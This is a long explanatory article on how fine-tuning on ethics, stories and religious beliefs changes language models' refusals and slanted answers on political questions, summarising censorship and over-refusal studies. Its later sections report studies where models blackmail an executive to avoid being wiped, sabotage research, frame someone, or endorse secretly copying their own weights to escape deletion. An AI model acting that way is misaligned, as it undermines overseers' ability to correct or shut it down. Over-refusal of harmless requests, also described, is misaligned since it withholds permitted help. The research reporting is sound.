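# How Fine-Tuning on Ethics and Stories Affects a Language Model's Refusals of Political Questions

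## What counts as a refusal of a political question, and how often models refuse now

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models and answer most of what people ask. A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the user asked for, with or without a reason. Developers build in most refusals on purpose, to keep the assistant from helping with weapons, fraud or abuse. But assistants also decline questions about dissidents, protests, heads of state and disputed territory, even though answering them wouldn't help anyone do harm.

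Further training a language model on moral reasoning, stories or dialogue in a character's voice may make it refuse more or fewer requests on subjects the training never touched. It is hard to say whether those subjects include politically sensitive questions, because researchers have studied ethical and narrative training and have counted political refusals, but have seldom done both in one experiment. Connecting the two bodies of work requires knowing what a political refusal is, how people count it, and how often it happens in models as their developers release them.

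### How a chat model is made, and where its refusals come from

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. It has no settled habit of refusing questions. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

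The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the answers paired with a set of prompts. If some prompts ask for bomb-making instructions and the answers are polite apologies, the model learns to apologise. In preference training, raters (people or other models) compare two replies to the same prompt, and the training pushes the model towards the one they chose. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Any of these methods can teach a model to refuse. For example, if a rater keeps preferring the more cautious reply about Taiwan, the model learns to be cautious about Taiwan, and possibly about other topics it processes in a similar way.

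Much of the experimental work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less computing power than full fine-tuning because it trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the weights themselves fixed. For example, if a block of weights W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), and the model computes with W + BA. The add-on has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original, and researchers can remove it.

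Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on machine-written articles, reports or stories instead of conversations. The model still predicts text as it did in pretraining, but the documents don't show it how to answer a user. If its refusals change afterwards, it didn't learn the change by copying refusals.

A provider can make a model refuse questions without changing its weights, either by placing standing instructions before every conversation or by running a separate filter that inspects the question and the answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is an error message in place of a reply, a canned refusal is a fixed text that appears in response to many different prompts, and a generated refusal is one the model composes afresh. The paper treats error and canned refusals as signs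 of an outside filter, and generated refusals as products of fine-tuning. This is a sensible assumption, though a fine-tuned model can also repeat a stock sentence word for word. The distinction matters here because fine-tuning changes the model's weights but leaves an outside filter unchanged.

### Harm refusals and political refusals

In a political refusal, a model declines a question because the subject is sensitive. For example, it might decline to answer "Who was Liu Xiaobo, and why did the Chinese government imprison him?" Liu was a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and explaining who he was would not help anyone do harm. A harm refusal is different because the model declines a request, such as one for step-by-step instructions for building a pipe bomb, when the answer could help someone do harm.

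You often can't tell from the wording of a reply which kind it is. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Liu Xiaobo, the model apologised and described itself as an assistant "created by DeepSeek to be helpful and harmless". It used safety language even though the question raised no safety problem.

A refusal is also not political in this sense just because the request is about politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one set of prompts that ask for help with election manipulation, military coups and ethnic persecution. A model that turns those down is refusing to assist with harm. The prompts in another set ask for help with lawful, nonviolent activity, such as organising a petition, and refusals of those are hard to explain except by the politics. Over-refusal falls between the two. It is the refusal of a harmless request that resembles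 a harmful one, and safety training often causes it. For example, a model might refuse a history question only because it contains the word "massacre".

### Refusal, slanted answer, full answer

A study of political questions can count three outcomes: refusals, slanted answers, and full answers. A slanted answer replies to the question but omits key facts or repeats an official line. Most studies count refusals because they are easy to count, but these counts can be badly misleading. In the invented figures below, a developer puts the same 100 political questions to a model before and after fine-tuning.

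| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 10 |
| Slanted answer | 20 | 50 |
| Full answer | 40 | 40 |

Refusals have dropped by three quarters, but the model's answers are no more candid. It now responds fluently to thirty questions it used to refuse, but leaves out the important part. This is arguably worse for the user, since a refusal at least shows that something is being withheld. The table could also show the opposite, with refusals staying at 40 while slanted answers become full ones, and a refusal count would miss that improvement.

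### Refusal rates by developer, language and subject

The most useful baseline for Chinese politics is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They put 145 questions to nine models, four from China and five from elsewhere, in versions from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I am unable" or "I do not know".

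With prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China ranged from 0%, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to 2.8%, for a version of Llama 2 called "uncensored". Some of that model's refusals may only mean that it lacked the answer, since "I do not know" is on the list of phrases counted as refusals.

Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. Pan and Xu use this comparison to test whether censored Chinese training text alone explains the Chinese models' refusals. If it did, switching to English should reduce refusals more than it does. They also looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive topics that Chinese search engines don't block, and found a considerably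 smaller gap between the groups. If the Chinese models were just overcautious or less capable in general, they should have done badly on these questions too.

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and require models to uphold "core socialist values". The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested predates the rules, and it refused least of the Chinese models. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference just as well. They say their comparison doesn't establish cause.

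The study also measured how often answers left out all the key facts. DeepSeek's replies did so about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. BaiChuan, which refused most often, did so only about 8% of the time. Ranking the models by refusals therefore gives a different order from ranking them by wrong answers, as in the invented table. In one failure, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. We can't tell from the reply whether this was suppression or an ordinary hallucination.

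All these rates come from questions that the researchers selected for sensitivity. People more often ask an assistant to write something, and models rarely refuse those requests. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models 36,000 writing requests each, in English and Chinese, on 60 political issues that concern the United States or China. A typical request was for a letter to the boss or the outline of a report. The models refused between 0.2% and 5.3% of the time, depending on the model, the language and the country. The stance of the texts varied far more. On issues that concern China, DeepSeek-V3 wrote entirely favourable texts 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. For GPT-4o-mini, an American model, the rates were 6.0% and 22.1%. A favourable letter about Chinese policy isn't necessarily slanted in the sense used here, since it may contain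 every relevant fact, but counting refusals would not reveal shifts of this size.

In a broader study, Noels and colleagues analysed about 156,000 replies from 14 models, in up to six languages, to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when prompted in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often when the prompt was in Chinese. Gemini, with its safety filters at their default setting, refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries, so political refusals also occur in models built outside authoritarian states.

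The study also looked for slanted answers, using an ingenious but shaky method. It counted a notable omission when a model left out a person's crime, or their advancement of a human right, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, Baidu's assistant, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them by this measure. However, the panel of models is mostly Western, so the standard for what is notable is mostly Western too. The models also reached 80% agreement on crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China, which is a very small sample for estimating a rate.

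### Telling a safety refusal from censorship

A raw refusal rate counts refusals from both motives together. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate them. Their dataset, PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts), has 3,600 prompts. Half are based on tweets that X removed for breaking its rules or at a government's request. The other half are based on a public list of prompts that are sensitive in China, which a language model adapted to other countries. The same model made the sensitive point of each prompt blunt and explicit.

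Seven models refused between 20% and 63% of these prompts outright. GPT-4o, which refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, refused 37%. Presumably a good part of that 37% is harm refusal, since some of the tweets already broke the platform's content rules and the rewriting sharpened them.

To separate the motives for refusing, Yadav and colleagues extracted the topics from each prompt and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. This question is harmless, so they count a refusal of it as censorship. They define a model's susceptibility as S = 1 − C/R, where R is the refusal rate on the original prompts and C is the rate on the harmless questions. S is the share of refusals that disappears when the pointed request is removed. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%, so S is about 81%. For a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, it fell from 25.8% to 11.8%,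 so S is about 54%.

The test is a good idea, but it doesn't support the conclusions the paper draws from it. The paper says most of the DeepSeek model's refusals are associated with censorship, but by its own formula only 46% are. More seriously, a model might discuss a topic in general but refuse a pointed, harmless question about it for political reasons. The model would answer the bland version, so the test would count this as a safety refusal. C therefore detects models that treat a whole topic as forbidden, but would miss subtler cases. The paper's highest rate, 26.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, results from a small denominator. The formula excludes replies that make no sense, which were 87% of this model's replies to the bland question. Outright refusals were 3.45% of all its replies.

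They also tried a more drastic method, erasing the model's internal representation of politics and then running the original prompts again. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 63% to 15%. This drop may not be evidence of political sensitivity, because the same treatment stopped LlamaGuard 3, a safety classifier, from producing any usable output, and a damaged model may refuse less for reasons unrelated to politics.

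A cleaner test keeps the request the same and changes the country. The Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, did this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) with ten commercial models, including Meta's own. It asked for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 34% of requests about restrictive ones (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* counts a country as restrictive if it has and enforces laws against criticising the authorities and Freedom House, which rates political freedom, classes it as "not free". For China alone, the refusal rate was 45%, according to *ИИ реже критикует власти стран, где есть законы, ограничивающие свободу слова*, a Russian-language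 news report by The Insider.

The Board sent its queries in English from an Australian address, so local law can't explain the pattern. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies weighing their own risks.

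According to the Board's summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Claude Opus 4 explained that protest materials could "potentially put individuals at risk". This concern about harm is plausible if the user is in Bangkok but makes little sense if the user is in Brisbane. The response is a political refusal by the definitions above, but it could well have come from ordinary safety training rather than any intent to censor. The comparison is also limited because the ten countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws. For example, English text mocking American presidents is much more common than English text mocking Cambodian ministers.

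Liu and colleagues ran something closer to an experiment. They wrote requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They also varied whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it asked the model to help organise people or only to express an opinion. These variations of eighteen topics gave 216 prompts. The table shows how often each group of models explicitly refused in English.

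| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four U.S. models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, drafted a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise the same. The U.S. models also have a gap, of about 23 points, which agrees with what the Board found using a cruder method.

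Chinese models refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed a view (59.7% against 32.6%), and the difference held even for rallies in the government's favour (53.7% against 23.6%). Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors target collective action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of the requests that merely criticised a government, even though they could tell criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that never refused the task labelled such criticism correctly 95% of the time.

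In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also asked whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular, relative to other harmful requests of similar severity. The estimate was 18.4 percentage points in that direction, but randomly shuffling the national labels produced one at least as large about a quarter of the time. Excluding the two most permissive U.S. models reduced the estimate to −0.9 points. With only four models on each side, an average by country of origin depends heavily on which models are included.

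### From refusal to reframing

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank by about 42 points. This was partly because the models deflected requests instead of refusing them outright. Replies that redirected the user or hedged too much to be helpful made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting these replies as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, though it remains smaller than in English.

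Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, followed this kind of change over time. They tested nine models that accept pictures as well as text, on 200 images from politically sensitive subjects, and collected 21,708 replies. A judge model marked each reply separately for refusal and for what they call state-aligned framing, which is a slanted answer in the government's favour. Calling tanks on Chang'an Avenue a "military parade" is an example. The set included four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

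| Qwen generation | Refusal | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Slant increases with each model generation. Refusals fall overall but rise slightly in the last generation, so the pattern is not fully explained by slant replacing refusals. Answers also became about four times as long.

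It is unclear how much of the rise in slant reflects a change in policy at Alibaba, because the generations differ in size and the last one has a new architecture. The data also can't rule out that newer models recognise more of what is in the picture, which Yang and colleagues found slant depends on. A model that sees only "a man in front of some vehicles" has no political content to slant. The rise is large enough that recognition probably doesn't explain all of it, but how much it explains is unknown.

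Their prompts without pictures are closer to the political questions that matter here. When the researchers asked a model to introduce a person or event by name, 25% of replies were refusals and 36.5% were slanted. When they showed a picture of the same subject, those rates were 1.4% and 9.8%. Across all nine models, 16.0% of replies to Chinese prompts were slanted, compared with 5.9% of replies to English prompts. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, so comparing refusal rates alone would make these models seem freer in Chinese.

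### Why the counts disagree

Another language model usually classifies the replies, because there are tens of thousands of them. This works well for refusals. Liu and colleagues checked their machine coding against people on 480 replies and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Judging slant is less reliable. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the main judge model caught only 44% of the replies that a majority of human experts had marked as slanted, though 86% of those it flagged were correct. If those proportions held for the whole collection, the true rate of slant would be about double the reported one. The experts also agreed much less with each other about slant (0.39) than about refusals (0.97 on the same scale). And since the newer Qwen models endorse the official line more openly, the judge may catch their slant more easily, which would exaggerate the trend.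 Word lists do worse than any judge model. One list found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers.

Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify all replies, including its own. They validated these classifications by measuring their agreement with the majority of three judge models, one of which was GPT-4o.

Counts of political refusals can include responses that reflect ignorance rather than censorship. Noels and colleagues found that some of their generated refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person, in one case because the prompt had misspelt the name. They point out that even these responses could be selective, since a model might admit ignorance about one country's politicians and invent facts about another's. Fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to admit ignorance would therefore raise its count of political refusals even if its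 treatment of politics stayed the same. Comparison questions about equally obscure athletes or chemists would reveal this, but hardly any studies include them.

Filters outside the model add refusals that training the model cannot remove. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Four topics returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty response. In the study by Noels and colleagues, Gemini refused far more with its safety filters at the default setting than with them off, although the two runs also used different versions of Gemini. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot shut down a conversation and erase it, which a test through the programming interface does not record. Researchers can avoid these filters by running an open-weight model on their own machines,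 as most fine-tuning experiments do.

Then there is the choice of questions, which may matter more than anything else. Here is one developer's family of models under four sets of prompts:

| Study | Prompts | DeepSeek model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | DeepSeek, 2025 | about 36% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 3,600 blunt prompts on several countries | R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8% |
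| Qiu and colleagues | 646 censored topics, in Chinese | R1 | 1.9% blocked or empty, about 11% more off topic |
| Lim and Röttger | Writing requests on issues that concern China, in Chinese | V3 | 3.7% |

The rates in this column can't be used to rank the models, because both the models and the definitions of refusal differ. They do show that how often DeepSeek refuses political questions depends on which questions are asked. Asking each of 145 questions 100 times gives a very precise refusal rate for those questions, but little information about how the model would respond to others.

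Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning avoids some of these difficulties, because the questions and the judge stay the same. But the comparison is still limited by how often the model refused before fine-tuning. A Western model that refuses 2% of Pan and Xu's questions refuses about three of them, so fine-tuning could make it refuse more but could hardly make it refuse noticeably less. To see political refusals fall, an experimenter has to start with many of them, which in practice means using a Chinese model or much more provocative prompts. With the provocative prompts, many of the refusals that disappear will have been over harm rather than politics.

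## Training a model to state moral beliefs without teaching it to refuse

A developer could train a model to say that abortion is wrong, and to explain why at length, without showing it any refusals of requests about abortion. If a user then asked for help arguing in favour of abortion, the model might refuse because of what it had learned to say, or it might help as usual. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested which happens. It is probably the closest published test of whether ethical fine-tuning alone changes refusals on contested subjects, because the training data contained moral beliefs but no moral refusals. The model did start refusing, but reliably only when the training also included some refusals unrelated to morality.

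### Why a base model, and why Catholic beliefs

If a model trained to say that murder is wrong then refuses to help with a murder, the refusal proves very little, because the model could have learned to refuse from its pretraining data. Text from the web now includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse such requests. When a developer fine-tunes a base model to answer questions as an assistant, the model can pick up the whole chatbot character, including refusals that nobody trained and even the claim that OpenAI made it. 1a3orn reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no ethics training, refuses fairly readily for this reason. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models also decline some harmful requests before any fine-tuning. One commenter on that post thought chatbot text in the pretraining data was plausibly part of why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

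Training a model on Catholic teaching makes it fairly easy to tell whether a refusal comes from the beliefs it learned or from the standard chatbot character. Ordinary assistants will list the benefits of contraception, so if the fine-tuned model refuses to, the refusal probably didn't come from the chatbot character. Abortion is a less clear test, because an ordinary assistant may already be wary of arguing for one side. Starting from a base model also helps, because it hasn't had the refusal training that a finished chat model has.

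### The three datasets and the results

1a3orn wrote the questions for three datasets by hand and had a DeepSeek model write the answers. The first dataset has ordinary questions about subjects such as maths, geography and history, and none of the answers are refusals. It teaches the base model to behave like an assistant.

The second has answers in the voice of a Catholic. Some of its questions are moral (whether the Church should change its view of abortion), and others are about doctrine or taste (what baptism does, which 13th-century thinker deserves more attention). None of the answers is a refusal, and many state a Catholic belief as fact instead of reporting that the Church teaches it.

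The third dataset consists of refusals for reasons other than morality. The user types gibberish, asks for information the model would need live internet access to find, or asks about something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of Venus. 1a3orn read about 320 of these refusals to make sure none appealed to harm or to right and wrong.

The main run used LoRA to fine-tune a Mistral base model with 12 billion parameters on 6,000 examples: 45% ordinary answers, 45% Catholic answers and 10% non-moral refusals. That makes 600 refusals, so the mix presumably repeated some of the 320. A second run omitted the refusals and split the examples evenly between the other two datasets. The test used about 40 prompts that a strict Catholic assistant would refuse, and 40 control prompts similar in form but on unrelated subjects. Another language model sorted the replies into acceptances, refusals and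 deflections.

| Training mix | Test prompts | Refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic answers and non-moral refusals | Offend Catholic teaching | 80% | 65–90% |
| Catholic answers and non-moral refusals | Unrelated controls | 8% | 3–20% |
| Catholic answers, no refusals | Offend Catholic teaching | 17% | 9–32% |

The second model also deflected or half-answered another 17% of the prompts.

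When a user asked the first model for arguments that abortion is good, it declined, saying "Obeying the command would require advocating for a morally evil act". When a user asked for three ways in which contraception had made the world better, it replied that contraception had not made the world better. The model also refused a few of the control prompts. It wouldn't explain why common arguments against communism are false, but 1a3orn later realised that this prompt didn't belong among the controls, because the Church has specific teachings against communism. It also refused to help someone persuade a friend to give up online games, saying this would be manipulative.

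### How much the numbers can bear

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula for a proportion, not from the post, and treat each set as 40 randomly drawn prompts. For 32 refusals out of 40, the formula gives 77.4% plus or minus 12.1 points. The difference between 80% and 17% is far too large to be due to chance. But 17% is not clearly different from the 8% on the control prompts, and the post gives no control rate for the second model. Training on Catholic beliefs alone may therefore have produced a few refusals or almost none.

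The intervals account only for chance in which prompts were in the set. They don't account for the same person having written both the training and test questions, variation between training runs, or mistakes by the judge model. 1a3orn doesn't consider such judges very reliable, but found that the 80% figure agreed with their own reading of the replies.

The experiments also lacked a run that combined the ordinary answers with the non-moral refusals but left out the Catholic answers. This gap bothers me more than it probably should, given the sample size.

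Without that run, nobody can say how many of the offending prompts the model would have refused anyway. The replies cite Catholic teaching and natural law, so it is unlikely that most of the 80% would remain without the Catholic training. Still, a model trained on Catholic answers could give a Catholic reason for a refusal it would have made anyway.

### An invented religion

Pretraining text contains many examples of Catholics refusing to do things their Church forbids, so the first experiment might show only that the model can copy them. To rule this out, 1a3orn invented a religion called Gramenism. Its God is the Eternal Blade, present in all grasses, and its great evil is monoculture. Believers don't eat single-grain bread, and they abhor lawns with only one kind of grass.

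With help from language models, 1a3orn wrote several catechisms and about 2,000 questions. DeepSeek then answered the questions from a believer's point of view, in a variety of styles. The training mix had the same proportions as before but twice as many examples, about 12,000. Again, none of the answers included a refusal on religious grounds. The resulting model refused about 60% of requests that went against Gramenist principles. The post doesn't give the number of test prompts. If there were 40 again, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 74%.

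Two of the three refusals printed in the post respond to users who asked why Gramenism is "dumb". These are weak evidence, because pretraining text is full of believers who won't mock their own faith, and the model only had to substitute a new name. The third, a refusal to help plant a monoculture lawn, is better evidence, because only the Gramenist data could have made a lawn objectionable. The model said the answer would be "harmful or misleading", a reason that appears in none of the training refusals. That is stock chatbot language, so the wording may well have come from pretraining.

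Some failures happened because the model had learned the religion badly. For example, it gave a recipe for single-grain bread and praised it for honouring the divine unity of one grain, the opposite of the doctrine. 1a3orn therefore suspects that larger models would refuse more consistently, and saw higher refusal rates in the Catholic experiment after switching from a 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that inferred beliefs predict a model's outputs better when the model is more capable. This is consistent with 1a3orn's suspicion, but it isn't a test of refusals.

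### Why unrelated refusals matter so much

1a3orn attributes the jump from 17% to 80% to the kind of character the training data implies. People push back when a question makes no sense. A model trained on data where even garbled questions always get answers learns to imitate an abnormally compliant person, who might not object on moral grounds either.

A more mundane explanation is that the model learned a template for refusals from the third dataset. DeepSeek's instructions listed acceptable reasons for refusing, so many of its refusals had similar wording. One was "Obeying the command would require real-time access to tools", and the Catholic model's refusal about abortion begins the same way. The model could have reused this wording and filled in a reason from its Catholic training.

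The dataset also included questions with false premises, such as the one about Venus. For a model that has learned to call contraception evil, a question about how contraception improved the world also has a false premise. Some of the 80% may therefore be refusals to say something untrue rather than to do something wrong. Repeating the experiment without the false-premise questions would help separate the two.

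Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that different kinds of refusal are related. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in six models. Both shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The Catholic experiment relies on transfer in this weaker direction.

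A model can, however, learn to refuse without training on an explicit "I can't help with that". *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. In one version, the answers to the harmful requests only explained what was dangerous or illegal about them. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then complied with 2% to 6% of harmful test requests. But all 256 of those examples left a harmful request unfulfilled, which the Catholic answers never did. To learn to refuse, a model may need training examples in which a request goes unfulfilled, whether or not the reply contains a refusal sentence.

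### From assertion to action

1a3orn concludes that models can generalise from what they assert to what they do. The best independent support comes from work in psychology by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, they fine-tuned models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone who believes they are incapable. On unrelated factual questions that they could answer correctly, these models said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Such training could raise any count of political refusals that includes "I don't know", although the answers in this study were not political refusals.

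Wu and colleagues also found that the speaker affected how far a trained belief spread to parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the belief gained 22.0 percentage points when the training sentences were the model's own replies, but 11.2 when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. If this holds for religion, answers that state Catholic beliefs in the model's own voice should change its behaviour more than answers that describe what Catholics think.

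A broader but less controlled experiment found a similar pattern. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used preference training to push eight models, including a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model, towards each of 15 values. Averaged across the models, refusals of harmful requests rose after training for honesty, empathy or legality and fell after training for deception or violence. They fell most after training for creativity, though it is not an immoral value. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of values as the Catholic one tries to, because the models were also instructed to express each value and the training data drew on safety datasets, which probably contain refusals. The researchers used prompts on 212 political issues, but only to see which values the texts expressed.

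*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-32B that a research consortium in 2027 had declared advanced AI models to be moral persons. The model scored highly on tests of how deeply it held this belief. In an interview about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five other scenarios, on topics such as shutdowns and unpaid AI labour, it behaved much like the original model. The author suspects that it needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to connect the belief to the situation. The Catholic and Gramenist prompts printed in the post mostly name the forbidden thing, which gives the model such a cue. It is unclear whether the models would still refuse a request that raised the same moral issue without mentioning abortion.

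A model's refusals can also be largely separate from its moral judgments. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal activity between matched requests. The model's refusals depended on a signal for harm and hardly at all on the broader moral content it used to judge right and wrong. Such a model could learn new moral opinions and keep its old refusals. However, the causal test covered only OLMo-3, and a similar check on Llama found that its refusals did draw on broader moral content. OLMo-3 had also learned to refuse through ordinary post-training, whereas the Catholic model learned its refusals and its creed together.

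Training a model to refuse may also change the beliefs it expresses. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning reduces the spiritual belief that models express, and that removing the refusal direction reverses the effect. The refusal direction is a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when a model is about to refuse.

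A model's statements about itself are still not a good guide to its conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are mostly generic descriptions of AI assistants. To find out whether a Catholic model refuses a request, a researcher has to send it the request, as 1a3orn did, rather than ask it what it would do.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either religious experiment. The two reader comments under the post suggest that the model is playing a character, a Catholic assistant who tends to refuse. A model that actually held the beliefs would give much the same refusals, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Zhang (2026) partly tests this by comparing four wordings of the same safety rules for fine-tuning. In all three model families, the wording without identity language gave stronger results on harmful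 requests than the others, including the creed-style wording. A model therefore doesn't need to be told who it is in order to refuse, though it could still infer a character from plain rules.

### What carries over to political questions

Abortion, contraception and communism are political subjects, and a list of arguments about them wouldn't help anyone do harm in the usual sense. The refusals therefore resemble political refusals, although the model's stated reason is that the request is immoral, not that the subject is sensitive. The post gives no separate refusal rate for political prompts.

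These refusals also depend on which side the user takes. The model refused to argue for abortion, but it would presumably have argued against it, since it was trained on arguments against it. Political censorship often applies to both sides. Chinese models, for example, refused many requests to organise rallies in the government's favour. A model that merely endorsed the government's views would have no reason to refuse these. Teaching a model an official ideology might make it refuse to argue against that ideology, but wouldn't explain why it avoids a subject altogether.

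The experiments also produced slanted answers. When asked for three reasons why abortion is good, the model trained without refusals listed some, but it began by saying that abortion is not good and ended by condemning it. The judge counted this as an acceptance. The Gramenist model also readily gave three reasons why liberal economics is false, all drawn from the teachings of Gramenism, a religion about grass.

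## Training on ethical advice, stories about AI and written principles

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done something similar to the Catholic experiment on a much larger scale. It trained models on ethical reasoning, advice to people in difficult situations, and fiction in which an AI behaves well. It wanted to stop the models from blackmailing people in tests, not to change how they handle politics, so it mostly measured blackmail. The evidence about political refusals is limited and comes from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models.

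### Tests that give a model the chance to do wrong

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three tests set in invented workplaces. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or continue its work. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The paper's misalignment rate is how often the model made the threat, sabotaged the research or framed someone.

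Nobody asks the model to blackmail Kyle. The model finds the opportunity by itself, so declining to blackmail him isn't a refusal in the sense used so far. A model that behaves perfectly in all three tests could answer every political question or refuse half of them.

Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, without tools or autonomous work. Kutasov and colleagues think the model behaved badly in the invented workplace because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. If that is right, ethical training works by changing the character the model falls back on when its training doesn't cover a situation. Political questions could be another such situation, so ethical training might also affect whether the model refuses them.

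### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on near copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A judge model then removed every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

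Next they sampled answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without being told to. With the best instruction, the assistant devoted more of each answer to its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
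|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
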